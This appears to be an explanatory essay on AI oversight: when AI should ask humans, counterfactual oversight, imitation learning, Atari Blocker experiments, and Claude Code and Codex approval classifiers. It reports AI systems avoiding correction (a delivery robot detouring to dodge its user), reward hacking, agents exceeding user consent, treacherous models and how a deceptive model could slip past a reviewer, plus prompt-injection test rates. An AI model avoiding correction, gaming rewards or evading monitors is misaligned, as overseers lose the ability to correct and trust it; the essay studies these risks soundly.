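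A wrong model can also lead an AI to mistake private knowledge for random error. Suppose Alice can choose from three hotels, and both price and distance from her meeting rise in equal steps from the first to the third. She picks the middle one because only that hotel has a lift. If Rob's model scores hotels only by a weighted sum of price and distance, no weights make the middle hotel the single best, so Rob will not follow her order however often she repeats it.

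This follows from a result in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders. With a correct model of what she cares about, such a robot can do better than one that always obeys, because it can correct for her mistakes. But when the model left out features she cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers who want an AI to err on the side of obedience should give it a more complex model of what people might care about.

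### An AI that avoids the answer

Even an AI with accurate beliefs may choose not to ask the human. The case for asking rests on Good's theorem, which assumes that the AI maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that either assumption will hold for real systems. Designers may prefer an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, and such an AI sometimes avoids free information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real AI would at best approximate it. If the AI recognises that it may update wrongly, in some situations it does better by refusing free information.

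The AI also can't be sure that an answer reveals what the person wants. It may mishear her, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Neth considers making the AI ignore these possibilities, but doubts that this would work, since an AI needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks. Neth illustrates the stakes with a case from Russell, in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Like Rob with the hotel, the AI may be so confident in its plan that it doesn't ask people, because they might answer wrongly. Neth grants that nothing in current AI architectures obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these arguments. The arguments show that deference can fail, but not how often it will.

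An essay by Paul Christiano on Arbital describes a delivery robot that avoids feedback for a simpler reason. The robot assigns a 60% chance to the user wanting a parcel at home and a 40% chance to her wanting it at work. It treats its best guess as its goal and heads for her home. If it passes the restaurant where she is having lunch, she may redirect it, which would be a loss under its current goal, so it takes a detour. One of Christiano's remedies is for the robot to learn her preferences about how it makes the delivery, as well as about the outcome. The robot can easily predict that she would object to being avoided, and it can act on that prediction by giving her the chance to correct it.

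### When the AI and the human see different things

The off-switch games in which each side sees only part of the situation show how much can depend on the AI's estimate. In a variant of the file-deletion example, Garber and colleagues suppose that the user's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, and that the AI has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. The payoffs from running the code are:

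| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version, the AI does best to always ask. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. If she sees the full version number, the AI does best to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B. She then refuses only on version 1.0, and the average is 4/3. The AI asks her less when she has more information, partly because she can now infer from being asked that the AI has code B.

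If the AI can first send the human overseer a message conveying everything it has seen, then always asking her is optimal. For more limited messages, Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message takes the AI from always asking to hardly ever asking.

These policies are the best available if the payoffs are right. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about. Suppose that running code A on version 1.1 also destroys the user's only copy of her photographs. The true payoff is then −20, and she knows this but the AI does not. The AI still runs code A without asking, and the average payoff falls to about −1.7. If it always asked, she would approve only on version 2.0, and the average would be 1.

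The AI's calculation is the same whether its payoffs are right or wrong, so it cannot reveal an error in them. Its designers could require it to ask every time. If the AI's payoffs are right, this rule lowers the average from 4/3 to 7/6, a loss of about 0.17. If they are wrong about the photographs, it raises the average by about 2.7. The rule is worth having if the designers think the chance of such an error is more than about 6%, even though the AI's own calculation shows only the loss.

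## Procedures for acting on a predicted answer

Requiring an AI to ask every time protects against errors in its payoffs, but people cannot keep up with a system that makes millions of decisions. If the water system adjusted valves ten million times a year and each adjustment took an engineer one minute to review, the reviews would require about 80 full-time engineers. Researchers have therefore designed procedures in which the AI usually acts on a predicted answer and a human answers only some questions.

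### A coin that decides whether to ask

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano proposes that a system consult a human at random and very rarely. Each time the system needs human feedback, it does the following:

1. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, such as 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, it sends the case to a human, with the relevant context. The human may reply long after the system has acted.
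3. Whether the coin comes up heads or tails, it predicts what the human would eventually say if the coin came up heads, and it acts on that prediction.

If the system has a 0.001% chance of consulting the human on each decision, it will consult them about 100 times in ten million decisions. It acts on its prediction even in those cases and uses the human's answer to train the predictor and check the prediction, not to decide the case.

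Since the system does not wait for the reply, the human can take much longer than someone approving each action in real time. Kumar (2016) reports, in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Christiano's example of an evaluator who spends several hours on a decision that a machine made in one second. At three hours each, 100 consultations would take one engineer about eight weeks. Christiano suggests that a group, or even a whole electorate, could also play the role. The system would then be predicting something close to a considered verdict, and each consultation would produce a real verdict to compare with the prediction.

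The system must be unable to predict the coin. Otherwise it could behave well in the cases a human will review and badly in the rest. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano has people choose the cases at random after the system has made its decision. If the system cannot foresee the choice, it cannot tell reviewed cases from unreviewed ones, so good behaviour in the reviewed cases is evidence about all of them. The prediction also depends on the coin being unpredictable, because a system that knew it would come up tails would have to estimate what a human would say in a situation it knew would not occur.

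Random review is much better at measuring common errors than at catching rare ones. If ten of the ten million decisions are disastrous, the chance that a human reviews any of them is about 1 in 10,000, and the review would come after the damage.

Christiano gives two reasons for not lowering the probability of consulting the human to zero. A human who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do, and a weak predictor needs regular answers to learn from. But a strong predictor could infer much of what it needs from other evidence, just as a person asked to be careful with some boxes can tell that the speaker would object to dropping them.

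According to Christiano, if the predictor is strong, any remaining failure is either a failure of the predictor or one that would also have happened with a human in charge. If an engineer would have refused a valve change because she had seen a crack, but the predictor has no information about the crack and predicts that she would approve, the predictor has failed. If nobody has seen the crack, she would have approved the change too.

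None of this makes an unwilling system safe. Christiano admits that every approach to oversight requires the system to "go along with it", because a flexible system that wanted to cut humans out would have many opportunities. Designers must either remove those opportunities or, more likely, make sure the system has no motive to use them. Predicting the human's answer does neither, and it adds another possible point of failure. Christiano considers this one minor compared with existing ones, such as the communication channel and the human's own understanding of the situation.

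Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds that the prediction must stay hidden until the human has answered, because it could otherwise influence the answer and make itself come true. The researcher Alex Turner objected that a capable system might be able to alter the human's answer or the comparison with it, since both are physical events. Wei Dai came to think that designers would need a system that minimises its error while acting as if it had no influence on the answer, which is a rather unnatural kind of agent to train. Accuracy can also be dangerous in itself, because if a hostile party is about to take over the channel through which answers arrive, the most accurate prediction is whatever that party will enter.

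### Asking when models of the human disagree

Another approach is to ask before acting, but only when the AI is unsure what the human would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator, an AI that tries to act as a particular human would. It starts with many models of her and updates their probabilities whenever she chooses an action. At each step it does the following:

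1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a small fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives to her choosing that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, it asks her to choose.

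Suppose one model of an engineer gives a 90% chance that she approves a proposal and another gives 60%. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 60% for approval and 10% for refusal, so the imitator approves 60% of the time, refuses 10% of the time, and asks her the remaining 30%. If both models gave a 50% chance of approval, the imitator would never ask her and would in effect flip a coin. Random error in her answers therefore doesn't lead the imitator to ask her once its models agree on how much of it there is.

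Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves once the evidence that the recommendations don't match their tastes exceeds 100 to 1. The AI imitating the agent begins with about half a million models of her. It was run 20 times for 32,768 steps, and about 12,300 steps in each run called for a recommendation. On average, it asked the agent for 487 of these, or about 4%, and no client left.

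They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop asking. The cubes of its probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite number, even over infinitely many steps. For example, the probability could be one over the square root of the number of steps so far, in which case the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

The safety guarantee depends on the imitator keeping the true model of the human among its candidate models. If the true model starts with a probability of one in a million and α is one in a billion, the probability that the imitator always keeps it is at least 99.9%. As long as it does, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the human would have been. For example, it will never by itself open a valve that the human would never open. Cohen and colleagues also show that an event that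 would have been extremely unlikely if the human had chosen every action remains unlikely with the imitator, provided that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

These guarantees are loose. If all the models of the travel agent start out equally likely, the proven limit on the sum of the cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the imitator asked her only 487 times. The guarantees also require that the imitator start with the true model among its candidates, and that the designers set α well below that model's starting probability, which they have to estimate. Cohen and colleagues concede that the requirement to include the true model is often unrealistic, because a computational model never matches a person exactly. If all of Rob's models of Alice leave out her need for a lift, they may all give the same wrong hotel, and then Rob will not ask her.

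In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post about this result, Christiano described a case where the imitator has to ask every time. Suppose there are 1,000 models, one of them correct, and 1,000 decisions. On 999 of the decisions, a single wrong model disagrees with all the others. On the remaining decision, all 999 wrong models recommend the same catastrophe, and only the correct one disagrees. The split is 999 to 1 every time, so the imitator cannot tell which decision is the dangerous one.

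Cohen accepted that the number of questions can grow this quickly but called the situation "preposterous" in the real world, arguing that ordinary observations would soon rule out most of the wrong models. If each answer ruled out half of them, 30 answers would narrow a billion models to about one. Christiano replied that a competent treacherous model would predict the human correctly until it chose to cause harm, so earlier answers would not rule it out. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, sketched a rule under which the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of the treacherous models' probability to the true model's. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the rule useless. The two sides disagreed about how many treacherous models there are and how simple they are, and neither could measure this.

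The imitator's use of the lowest probability, rather than an average, matters most when another AI searches for actions that the predictor would allow. Suppose that, of 100 equally likely models, 99 give a plan no chance of committee approval and one gives it certainty. The average is 1%, but the lowest is zero. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how an AI can exploit the small probabilities that an ordinary predictor leaves open. In the experiment, an AI played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. A fixed budget limited how far the AI could depart from an ordinary language model's predictions of what a teacher would say next. The AI learned to say little or nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring treated an empty reply as neutral. These near-silent conversations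 stayed within the budget, although the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would look like them.

An imitator that uses the lowest probability would avoid this in theory, but Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute that probability. Developers could train several models and ask a human when the models disagree. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

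Practical systems use simpler measures of doubt. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language model that grades factual answers searches the web when it is uncertain, then grades the answer again and flags it for human review if still uncertain. A model's confidence can be a poor guide to when human review is needed. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, a 2026 paper on automated judges, set a target of 85% agreement with humans. A method that took GPT-4's confidence at face value missed the target in every run on two of the four datasets.

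### Handing over for good

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried a cruder form of substitution, in which a human made every decision for a few hours and none after that. Their AI agents learned three Atari games by trial and error. The researchers defined a catastrophic outcome for each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the player's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*.

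For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched the agent play a slowed-down game and blocked each action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a small neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little, and it oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

The agents learned to play *Pong* and *Space Invaders* well and caused no catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The *Pong* Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

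*Road Runner* was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the pursuing Coyote to kill it. The Blocker missed this, probably because the position looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The agent had no model of the Blocker and found the gap by random exploration, so a predictor's high score on past decisions is weak evidence that it will stay reliable against a system that gains from the predictor's mistakes.

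Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs. In *Pong*, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and training the Blocker required 120 examples of catastrophes, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred in only about one observation in 100,000, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimated at least a year.

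Modern networks would probably learn from fewer examples. Developers now use approval classifiers, which do a similar job to the Blocker, for coding agents. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned agent that decides when to interrupt a robot in training, what the robot should do instead, and when to give back control. Unlike in the Atari experiment, a human can still take over.

### What happens when the prediction is wrong

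| Procedure | What decides whether to ask | When the human answers | If the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oversight | A coin that the AI cannot predict | Usually after the AI acts | The AI acts on the error, and a human may discover it later |
| Asking on disagreement | The AI's own models of the human | Before the AI acts | The AI may ask if a plausible model disagrees, and otherwise acts on the error |
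| Handover in Saunders and colleagues | The researchers, once | Only before the handover | The AI acts on the error until someone notices the harm |

Asking the human when the models disagree can prevent a disaster, but it misses any error that all the models share. Asking at random can reveal a shared error because it selects cases regardless of how confident the AI is, though usually too late to prevent harm in the case where the error is found.

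*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent that asks a human mentor questions at random times and uses the answers to improve its predictions of what she would do. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for a similar situation in which it asked for help and she chose the predicted action. If it finds none, it asks her and follows her answer. Because it asks when a situation is unfamiliar, rather than when predictions disagree, it can ask even when it has only one prediction.

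Over a long enough run, the agent's average result provably approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the share of decisions on which it asks the mentor falls towards zero. This holds even if some mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes that an action the mentor takes in one situation is about as safe in a similar one, and that the agent can measure how similar two situations are.

This procedure can require many questions. For T decisions, where n numbers describe each situation, the proven limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, ten million decisions could require about 180,000 questions if n is 1 and about 4.8 million if n is 10. Using Christiano's coin would require about 100 questions for the same number of decisions.

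## Coding agents: where approvals have already been replaced

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let a model take over most of the approvals that users had been giving their coding agents. A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. The developer is the overseer, and each click on "approve" or "reject" is an oversight input.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before it ran a command or modified a file. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, a setting in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It began as a preview on one business plan, and by July anyone could turn it on. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on four subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October the company announced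 that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*).

OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. It used to stop and ask the user before doing anything beyond that. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a second agent instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users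 faced three questions instead of 720.

### Approval fatigue

Both companies say they replaced manual approvals partly because people had stopped paying attention to them. This is called approval fatigue, and it tends to happen when people must approve many requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March.

Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which allows it to do almost anything a program can do. Without review by a model, these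 users' commands would often have run with no review.

Most requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, provides better evidence. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, but 61% of this group also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to report this (70% against 43%). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts.

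Part of the problem is that prompts can leave out what users need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run a script can look routine without showing what the script contains, so even an attentive user may have no basis for approving it.

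*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than what people want. If a predictor trained on such approvals replaced the user, it would repeat decisions made out of fatigue as if they were the user's preferences.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task and wait for approval before it edits anything. The same users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Someone who knows only these rates can predict the answer to a prompt much more reliably than the answer to a plan. The uncertainty is about 0.19 bits for a prompt and 0.96 bits for a plan, where the maximum for a yes-or-no answer is 1 bit.

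A coin flip would score even higher, so a high score in bits doesn't mean that the answers about plans are good. But many of them probably carry private knowledge, because the user can compare what the agent intends to do with what she wanted. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt their agents, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan lets the user catch misunderstandings before the work starts.

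Plans also give her more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different agents show people when asking for approval, and finds that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative. The least informative is a single line of command text, which is also the most common in practice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected such previews when reviewing code less often approved several types of sensitive action without close review.

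The contrast suggests that a company could remove most permission prompts and lose little, but would lose a lot if it also removed plan approval. It doesn't prove this, because users may reject a plan only to change its style or add something they have thought of. Even so, when a user requests a change, the agent learns something it had failed to predict.

### How the two reviewers decide

Claude Code first applies any rules that the user has set. It then lets most file reading and most edits within the project go ahead, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a decision in two stages:

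1. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
2. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

Across 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, the quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the reasoning stage reduced this to 0.4% but also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

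The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its actions. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic tried withholding the user's messages too. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it lacked the messages that showed what they had authorised.

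Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A general request to tidy up old work, for example, does not authorise deleting it in bulk. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads it would normally allow. Anthropic cautions that this protection can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message, so it recommends a fixed rule where the user needs a guarantee.

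Codex's reviewer gets more of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant actions and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, as long as doing so changes nothing. It weighs the likely harm against the security policy and what the user wanted, and approves some risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them.

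When either reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to proceed. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts its work after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. A Codex user can also approve one denied action for a single retry. The reviewer model takes this approval into account when it checks the action again, but it may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

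Both products therefore involve the human mainly after the reviewer refuses an action. If the reviewer wrongly approves an action, it runs and nobody has to look at it. With Christiano's coin, a person would also check some approved actions, so the developer could find out if the reviewer had become too lenient.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before it changed the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

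The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
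| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 116 commands that the classifier allowed are the best test of whether a human adds anything. Testers caught 6 of them, or about 5%. At their overall rate they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the classifier stopped alone. If one command in 1,000 were this dangerous in ordinary work, people who did as well as the testers would have to read about 175,000 prompts to stop one command that the classifier had missed.

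The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason the overall rate was low, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start of a session. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help only a little unless the prompts also gave them more information or they had more reason to care.

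The testers had little reason to care, because they weren't working on their own projects and had no data to lose. They also had no special knowledge of what the code was for, so the test left out most of the private knowledge that could make a human answer worth having alongside a good classifier. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the right answer didn't depend on what anyone had meant by an earlier instruction. Although the result is strong evidence that people click through prompts, it is weak evidence about what an attentive project owner could add.

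The experiment also didn't count needless blocks, so a useless reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. The March figure of 0.4% needless blocks makes this less of a worry, although it comes from an earlier version of the classifier. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result.

Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will have more serious accidents partly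 because more of the work in them could cause one.

### Mistakes about consent

The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases in March. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

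In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it tried made the classifier worse overall.

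The user could have settled such a case in seconds, because she knew what she had meant. Asking is likely to be most valuable in these cases, but the experiment with 1,053 testers included none. An 89% success rate on obviously dangerous commands is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier misreads an ambiguous instruction.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. In a separate test, it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for example by transferring data that it shouldn't have or doing something irreversible. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because real traffic at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions to test on. Auto-review's miss rate of about 10% is close to the classifier's 11% in the tester study, but the cases were too different to rank the two reviewers.

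Outside firms also tested the systems with attacks. The safety company Apollo Research ran synthetic attacks against auto mode, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile text in the material an agent reads could turn the agent against its user. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without a reviewer, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the agents themselves account for almost all of the Claude result. The reviewer made more difference for Codex, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time without Auto-review and 5.83% with it.

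### A poor predictor of the click

Neither reviewer is trying to predict what the user would click, though these products resemble Steiner's argument put into practice, with a model giving the answer and the human no longer needed. A program that always predicted approval would be right on 97% of Claude Code's prompts. To do better, a predictor would have to find prompts that users are more likely to reject than approve. Looking for dangerous commands wouldn't be enough, because testers approved 86% of those.

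In the experiment, always approving would have matched the tester's decision in 910 of 1,053 cases and stopped nothing. The classifier matched the tester in only 247 cases, 137 that both blocked and 110 that both allowed. It was a much better check than the testers, but it predicted their decisions very poorly. In OpenAI's tests, likewise, a reviewer that always approves would score 100% on requests that users had approved, slightly better than Auto-review, and zero on the dangerous ones.

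Both reviewers estimate something closer to the user's considered verdict, meaning what she would say with time to think. The 52 real cases fit this reading, since Anthropic took them from refusals and later flags rather than routine clicks. The match is only approximate, because the reviewers also enforce rules that the companies or the user's employer wrote. For example, Claude Code's classifier should never approve sending a user's secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

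The companies offer evidence that users' own answers were often bad and that a different judgment did better. That can be a good reason to replace users' approval, but it doesn't support the claim that a faithful prediction of the overseer would be safe, because a faithful prediction of these users would have approved most of the dangerous commands.

It also makes the reviewers harder to check, because someone has to decide which actions the user would have rejected on reflection. That was easy in the experiment, where the commands were clearly dangerous, but it is much harder when the danger depends on what the user meant. Most of the classifier mistakes that Anthropic examined were in cases of this harder kind.

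### High-stakes work

Both companies advise against relying on their reviewers alone when a mistake would be serious. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When it made auto mode the default in August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers misled it into approving commands. They add that it is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. It could also do damage inside the sandbox, because Auto-review judges only requests to leave it.

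Some customers draw a similar line. The Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", a point that also arises where the law requires human oversight. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A reviewer that is given mainly commands and instructions probably has little information about how a colleague will take a message, while the person sending it may know a lot.

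The advice to go back to manual review assumes that people will then review carefully. Anthropic's own experiment gives some reason to doubt this, although people may pay more attention to their own live systems than testers did to a stranger's code. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who work on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

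## When a model of the judge does better than the judge

Most of Anthropic's testers made the same mistake, so a prediction of their clicks would have repeated it. Other mistakes vary from one occasion to the next. A doctor may rate a patient differently when tired than when rested. A model fitted to the doctor's past ratings leaves out most of this variation, so it can be more accurate than the doctor.

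Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping, and their work on it is the oldest evidence that a prediction can take a person's place. In this research, a judge is anyone who rates cases from recorded facts. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes the method. A psychologist rates many patients using scores from the same set of tests. A linear regression then finds the weights for those scores that best reproduce the ratings, and the weighted sum becomes the model. Building it doesn't require knowing which patients were really ill.

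### The lens model

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows when the person or the model will be more accurate. Accuracy here means the correlation between the ratings and the true outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It depends on four numbers:

- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of the recorded facts that best predicts them.
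- R_s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model of the judge. Researchers usually call it consistency.
- G is the correlation between the model of the judge and the best model of the outcomes.
- C is the correlation between the part of the outcomes and the part of the judge's ratings that these two models fail to predict.

The equations are

judge's accuracy = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

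model's accuracy = G·R_e

so the model is more accurate when

G·R_e·(1 − R_s) > C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

The left side is what the model gains by applying the judge's weights the same way every time. The right side is what it loses by dropping everything else in the judge's ratings, including private knowledge and any skilful use of the recorded facts that a weighted sum can't express.

Suppose an engineer rates how risky it would be to close each of several water plants, with R_e = 0.8, G = 0.75 and R_s = 0.8. A model of her ratings has an accuracy of 0.60. If her departures from the model are random error, C is zero and her own accuracy is 0.48. If she has seen cracks that the records don't mention, C is positive. Her accuracy equals the model's when C is one third, and rises to 0.66 when C is 0.5.

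Now suppose that she is much more consistent, with R_s = 0.98. She then needs a C of only about 0.10 to be as accurate as the model. Her judgments contain little random error for the model to remove, so she can be slightly more accurate than the model even if her departures from it reflect only a little knowledge.

Bootstrapping therefore supports substitution for nearly the opposite reason from Steiner's. Steiner's argument relies on accurate prediction, but a perfect prediction of the committee's vote includes every mistake the committee would have made. The model of the engineer improves on her only where it fails to predict her. An AI that also knew how she had slept could predict the mistakes she makes when tired, and it would have to leave them out on purpose to do better than she does.

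### Twenty-nine psychologists and 861 patients

Goldberg tested the method on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The data covered 861 psychiatric patients, each clearly diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how psychotic each patient seemed, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among these scores. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores should have been a poor substitute for a clinician's judgment.

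| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Simple formula based on real diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person. The result held on new cases. When Goldberg built each model from half the patients and tested it on the other half, 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist. When he built them from only a tenth of the patients, 72% still were.

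But the improvement was small. If half the patients were psychotic and the ratings in each group followed a bell curve, going from 0.28 to 0.31 would mean about one more correct diagnosis per 100 patients. In the lens model's terms, perfect consistency added about 0.07 to the typical psychologist's accuracy, and dropping what the weighted sum couldn't capture took away about 0.05. The balance varied, and in one group of 181 patients the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the typical model 0.13.

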